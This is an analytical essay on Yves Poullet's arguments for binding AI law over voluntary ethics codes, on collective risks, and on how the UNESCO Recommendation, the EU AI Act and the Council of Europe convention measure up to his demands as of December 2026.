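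The new rights have had some success. In February 2008, in a case about remote police searches, the German Constitutional Court recognised a right to the confidentiality and integrity of computer systems. Poullet thinks the decision follows the court's 1983 reasoning point by point, and it comes close to protecting a virtual home. The Finnish case shows that the right to a pseudonym cannot be absolute, and Poullet accepts that police and courts may identify suspects.

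The GDPR also requires companies to build data protection into their systems, but it lets the companies make the design decisions and does not require the democratic deliberation that Poullet and Rouvroy wanted.

### EU law in 2026

In 2019, Poullet worried that EU law was moving towards giving people "ownership" of their data, though he admitted that he was exaggerating a little. EU law has not given them ownership. The Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, lets users of connected products such as cars obtain the data they generate and share them with others, but does not make them owners. The law is more ambiguous about trade in personal data. A 2019 directive on digital content states that personal data are not a commodity, yet gives consumers contractual rights when they supply data instead of paying.

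The main dispute about consent concerns companies that let people choose between paying and being tracked. Meta introduced this choice on Facebook and Instagram in 2023. In 2024, the EU's data protection authorities concluded that large platforms could not, in most cases, obtain valid consent by offering only those two options. In April 2025, the European Commission fined Meta €200 million under the EU's competition rules for digital platforms. Meta later committed to offering a version with less personalised ads from January 2026. The authorities' position fits Poullet and Rouvroy's argument about poverty, because a subscription protects only those who can afford it.

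The idea behind P3P has also returned. In November 2025, the Commission proposed that browsers transmit people's privacy choices automatically. Unlike P3P, the proposal would oblige websites to respect those choices.

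## Why does he want binding law for AI as well as ethics?

Poullet thinks ethical principles for AI, like a browser setting that transmits people's privacy choices, are useful only if the law makes others respect them. He considers whether such principles are enough without law in *À propos de quelques documents internationaux relatifs à l’éthique de l’intelligence artificielle* (2021), the French version of his editorial objecting to long lists of values. International organisations were then producing many sets of principles. The OECD had adopted a recommendation in 2019, and UNESCO was drafting one. A Council of Europe committee was studying whether to write a treaty, and the European Parliament had already drafted a complete regulation.

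### Codes as an alibi

Poullet distinguishes ethics, which he sees as open questioning, from codes of ethics, in which companies or professions publicly list the standards they promise to follow and to impose on their suppliers. Such codes are soft law, which legislators and judges may or may not take up. A company with a code can argue that new legislation is unnecessary, and Poullet warns that ethics may then become an "alibi" for refusing binding rules.

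He thinks the OECD recommendation, though good in content, lends itself to this use because the OECD has always defended self-regulation. UNESCO's draft met a similar objection. UNESCO's Director-General reported suggestions that the text should be bolder and call for a stronger international legal framework.

The best argument against relying on codes comes from a 2020 study by CAHAI, a Council of Europe committee, which Poullet quotes at length. CAHAI observed that those who develop and sell AI do not always have the same interests as those it may harm. For example, a bank and its customers both want a fraud detector to be accurate, so a voluntary standard for accuracy may work well. But the bank profits if a profile shows which customers will put up with higher charges, so it has little reason to write a code against such profiling. CAHAI therefore accepted soft law as a supplement to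 legislation, especially where interests coincide and there is no substantial risk to human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

Poullet prefers top-down co-regulation, in which public authorities set the principles and leave private parties some freedom in applying them. The editorial presents this as the Council of Europe's position, but in a footnote Poullet himself calls the move from self-regulation to co-regulation "necessary" for disinformation.

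Human rights already give Poullet's main values a legal form that courts can enforce. In *IA, Erreur et Droit* (2020), a talk written for a conference in Lille, he argues that this is not enough. He thinks ethical principles become effective only when institutions supervise AI and when the companies behind it have to answer for its effects on society.

His complaint about long lists of values is part of the same argument. He fears that they confuse the public and weaken the values that matter. They also make it easier to comply on paper. For example, if transparency is treated as a value in itself, a company can satisfy it by publishing a description of its system. Poullet sees transparency as a means to autonomy and non-discrimination, so the description has to be good enough for somebody to discover discrimination and contest it.

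### The charge that companies invented "ethical AI"

Two critics Poullet cites are harsher. Ben Wagner argued in a 2017 essay on ethics as an escape from regulation that governments unable or unwilling to regulate treat ethics as the "easy" or "soft" option. In December 2019 Rodrigo Ochigame, who had researched AI ethics at the MIT Media Lab, wrote in *The Intercept* that technology companies had promoted "ethical AI" to avoid legally enforceable restrictions.

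Poullet shares Wagner's worry about alibis but rejects Ochigame's conclusion. He replies that ethical principles continue into human rights law and will support future legislation, as they did in the European Parliament's draft. He also expects judges to consult recommendations and best practices when deciding what a careful developer should have done.

This does not quite answer the charge. Ochigame was writing about why companies paid for research on ethics, whereas Poullet describes what legislators and judges may later do with the results, so both could be right. Poullet's point about judges also raises a problem, because if courts judge carefulness by codes that companies wrote, the companies will have set the standard for their own conduct. It would be safer for courts to rely on texts that public bodies adopted after hearing the people affected, and Poullet's preference for top-down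 co-regulation suggests he would agree.

His other defence of the ethics documents is that they drew attention to risks that lawyers had neglected.

### Collective risk

A collective risk is a risk of harm to a group, a democracy, the rule of law or the environment, where the harm exceeds the sum of harms to individuals. Poullet's examples are quite different, and some are much more collective than others.

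The profiling of schoolchildren comes closest to an ordinary individual wrong. In his Hyderabad lecture, Poullet feared that schools might use AI to predict pupils' intellectual capacity and then treat the promising ones differently. In the editorial, he mentions a "scandal" in Bristol, where he says pupils were profiled for school selection and commercial purposes, but he gives no source. If he means the city council's well-known database on families, its purpose was to identify children who might need help from social services. A child whom a system wrongly rates as weak has a personal complaint, but the harm is also collective, because a whole category of children may meet lower expectations without knowing that the category exists. In the Lille talk, Poullet shares Lobet-Maris's concern that people in such groups can hardly defend themselves together.

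Disinformation is more clearly a collective harm, since a false story may affect an election while doing almost no harm to any one reader. Energy use is an extreme case, because nobody can trace damage from climate change to a particular AI system. In *Beyond AI Ethics UNESCO Recommendations*, slides for a workshop in Nairobi, Poullet (2021) claims that computing consumes more than 5% of "natural resources". He presumably means electricity, but he cites no source for the figure.

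He also gives two less familiar examples in the Lille talk. An insurer that uses sensors to calculate a separate premium for every driver abandons the sharing of risk that insurance law is based on. Police who act on a prediction of crime abandon the principle that only an offence justifies their intervention. In both cases a technical system replaces a legal principle without a parliamentary vote.

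Data protection law deals with these problems poorly. The GDPR covers only personal data, although many AI systems combine personal and anonymous data. It places duties on the organisations that control or process the data, but not on everyone who helps build a system. Poullet thinks it also relies too much on individual consent. He thinks it has useful tools against individual risks, including the rule that organisations must be able to prove their compliance, but he concludes that it could not take on collective risks as such without going beyond its purpose. Protecting personal data can even conflict with addressing collective risks. For example, an auditor checking whether a system discriminates against an ethnic group may need to know people's ethnicity, which data protection law normally keeps from auditors.

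### Are individual rights still enough?

Near the end of the editorial, Poullet asks, without answering, whether human rights centred on the individual are still adequate when AI threatens the environment, democratic structures and the rule of law.

This question is difficult for Poullet because he starts from dignity, which he defines in terms of the individual. The UNESCO draft he presented in Nairobi also defined it as the equal worth of "each individual human being". A data centre that wastes electricity, for example, does not treat anybody merely as a means. The wider sense of dignity in his work on vulnerability is more helpful. If everyone has a right to what a dignified life requires, the state must protect a habitable environment and a working democracy because people need them. This covers most of his examples, but it gives no reason to protect an ecosystem that no human being depends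 on.

The European Court of Human Rights has since shown that individual rights can cover more than Poullet's question implies. In *KlimaSeniorinnen v. Switzerland* (2024), four elderly women and an association complained that Switzerland was doing too little about climate change. The court rejected the women's own complaints because climate change had not affected them severely enough to make them victims legally. But it accepted the association's complaint and found that Switzerland had violated the right to private and family life, the same right it applied to the Finnish boy in the fake advertisement. A positive obligation can therefore cover a collective harm if a group may bring the case.

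In Nairobi, Poullet praised the UNESCO draft for basing its approach on solidarity. He quoted Mogobe Ramose, a philosopher who writes on the African tradition of Ubuntu, on how individuals and communities complete one another. Poullet might look for an answer here, but he does not explain how such solidarity would limit, or be limited by, each person's dignity.

### What he asks for

Poullet's practical demands are clearer than his theory of collective risk. They are spread over the lectures of 2020 and the editorial:

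- Those who develop and run high-risk AI systems should assess the risks from the design stage onwards and continue while the systems are in use.
- An external and independent body should assess the riskiest systems.
- National and international data ethics agencies should evaluate AI, or have accredited bodies do so, and should hold their debates in public. Their members should come from several disciplines and represent companies, consumers, public administrations and human rights groups.
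- Human beings should always be liable for what robots do.

Much of this matches the European Parliament's draft regulation of October 2020, which would have required accredited external auditors to assess every high-risk system. Poullet also points to Denmark, Germany and the United Kingdom, which had already set up data ethics commissions.

He wants new agencies because existing regulators each see only part of the problem. When Europe's data protection authorities proposed supervising AI themselves, Poullet objected in *Vers un droit européen de l'intelligence artificielle* (2021) that this made sense only for risks to individual freedoms. His objection is fair, although a body with members from every interested group may find it harder to reach a decision than a regulator with a narrow task.

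In the Lille talk, Poullet supports a compromise on liability that European experts proposed in 2019. He does not mean that a particular human being must always pay. Liability based on fault would often leave victims with nothing, because many firms contribute to an AI system and its workings are opaque. Strict liability for every producer might discourage innovation. The experts therefore wanted the party with the most control over the risk to bear the main responsibility. If a care robot pushes an old man down the stairs because of a programming error, its manufacturer would usually pay, and the care home would have to hand over the robot's logs so that others could establish the cause. Operators of high-risk systems would need insurance.

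### What states adopted

Three texts now address many of these issues. UNESCO adopted its Recommendation on the Ethics of AI in November 2021. The EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention on AI followed in 2024.

| | UNESCO Recommendation | EU AI Act | Council of Europe convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Not binding | Binds companies and public bodies directly | Binds states that ratify it |
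| Risk assessment before and during use | Recommends it | Requires it for high-risk systems | Requires states to provide for it |
| External audit | Encourages it | Requires it for only some high-risk systems | Leaves it to states |
| Agencies and public debate | Suggests independent ethics officers | Creates supervisory authorities and an advisory forum | Requires oversight bodies and encourages public consultation |
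| Liability | Keeps responsibility with people and companies | Provides for fines but not for compensation | Requires accountability and remedies |

The Recommendation is closest to Poullet's ethics. It describes human dignity as the foundation of human rights and states that AI systems should not have legal personality. As Hu shows in *UNESCO's humanistic approach to information ethics*, the Recommendation also lists transparency among its ten principles rather than its values. It describes transparency as often an essential precondition for respecting human rights, which is close to Poullet's view that transparency is a means.

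UNESCO says all 193 of its member states adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, but a government that ignores it breaks no law. In Nairobi, Poullet had called the draft "very complete and courageous" but acknowledged that it was not binding. His praise is not surprising, since he was speaking as vice-chairman of UNESCO's Information for All Programme (IFAP). The worldwide convention he had proposed a year earlier would have gone much further.

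The AI Act sets the most detailed duties and mentions dignity mainly in its recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain a law's purpose. It sorts AI systems by risk. According to *Règlement IA* (2026), an overview by the French data protection authority CNIL, the Act bans practices such as social scoring and exploiting people's vulnerability, and imposes strict requirements on high-risk systems such as those used in recruitment.

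Poullet had commented on the European Commission's draft of April 2021. Poullet considered it more pragmatic and "less generous" than the Parliament's text, because it concentrated on individual freedoms and paid less attention to collective risks. He welcomed the end of self-regulation for dangerous systems. But he criticised several details, and the final Act met some of his objections:

- The draft banned only public authorities from social scoring. The Act extends the ban to companies.
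- The draft protected people whose vulnerability came from age or disability. The Act adds people in a difficult social or economic situation.
- The draft gave citizens no way to complain. The Act lets anyone complain to a supervisory authority, and consumer associations can bring collective actions.

The final text also gives more weight to collective risk. Its aims include protecting democracy, the rule of law and the environment. It classes systems used to influence voters as high-risk and requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess risks to society as a whole. It does little about energy consumption beyond requiring developers of general-purpose models to document it.

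The Act falls furthest short of what Poullet wanted on external audit. For most high-risk systems that are not part of a regulated product, the provider checks its own compliance. Poullet had warned in 2021 that internal assessment might lead to laxity. Barichella (2023), in a policy paper for the Jacques Delors Institute written before the final agreement, also criticised the reliance on self-assessment, as well as the excessive weight given to individual risks. The EU is stricter in its Digital Services Act of 2022, which requires very large online platforms to assess the risks they pose to elections and public debate, and to have independent auditors examine their compliance every year.

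The Council of Europe's convention grew out of CAHAI's study. Its Article 7 obliges states to take measures to respect "human dignity and individual autonomy" throughout the life of an AI system. Of the two binding texts, only the convention directly states a duty about dignity. The convention also obliges states to protect democratic processes. The Council of Europe opened it for signature in September 2024, and it needed five ratifications, including three from the Council's member states, to enter into force.

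The duty has large exceptions. The organisation's parliamentary assembly had always held that the convention should cover private companies (PACE, 2024). The final text requires states to address the risks that companies create, but each state can choose whether to apply the convention's rules to them or take other measures. States may also exempt activities that protect national security. Poullet regards dignity as unconditional and uses it to rule out constant surveillance, which governments usually justify on security grounds.

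Neither binding text settles who compensates victims. The EU's 2024 directive on product liability partly does. It treats software as a product and gave member states until 9 December 2026 to adapt their laws. The directive covers injury, damage to property and loss of data, so it would help the old man whom the robot pushed, but not someone whom a facial recognition system wrongly identified as a suspect, a harm Poullet also wanted the law to recognise. The Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025.

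### What applies in December 2026

Only part of the AI Act applies so far. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, the law will take full effect in 2028. The first bans have applied since February 2025 and the duties for general-purpose models since August 2025. Companies must also tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot.

In July 2026 the EU published an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* describes it as a mixture of delays, simplifications and new prohibitions. The new prohibitions cover AI that produces child sexual abuse material or sexual deepfakes. They took effect on 2 December 2026, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. Someone who makes a sexual deepfake of another person uses that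 person merely as a means, so dignity supports the deepfake ban more directly than it supports most of the AI Act.

The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. The National Law Review reports that the omnibus moved them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as education, employment, credit and policing. For systems embedded in products such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope, a leasing-industry trade association.

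A main reason for the delay was that the technical standards were not ready. The Act lets private standards bodies work out what its requirements mean in practice, and a company that follows their standards is presumed to comply. This is the kind of top-down co-regulation Poullet recommends, but he did not discuss the weakness that delays by private bodies also delay the public rules.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act overregulates AI, especially high-risk systems, and that the omnibus made mostly cosmetic changes and gained time. In 2021, Poullet foresaw complaints about the administrative burden but still thought the European approach was worth trying.

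The delay affects his example of a school that uses AI to assess its pupils. The school must already comply with the GDPR, but until December 2027 the AI Act does not require the developer to manage the risk that the system misjudges a whole group of pupils.
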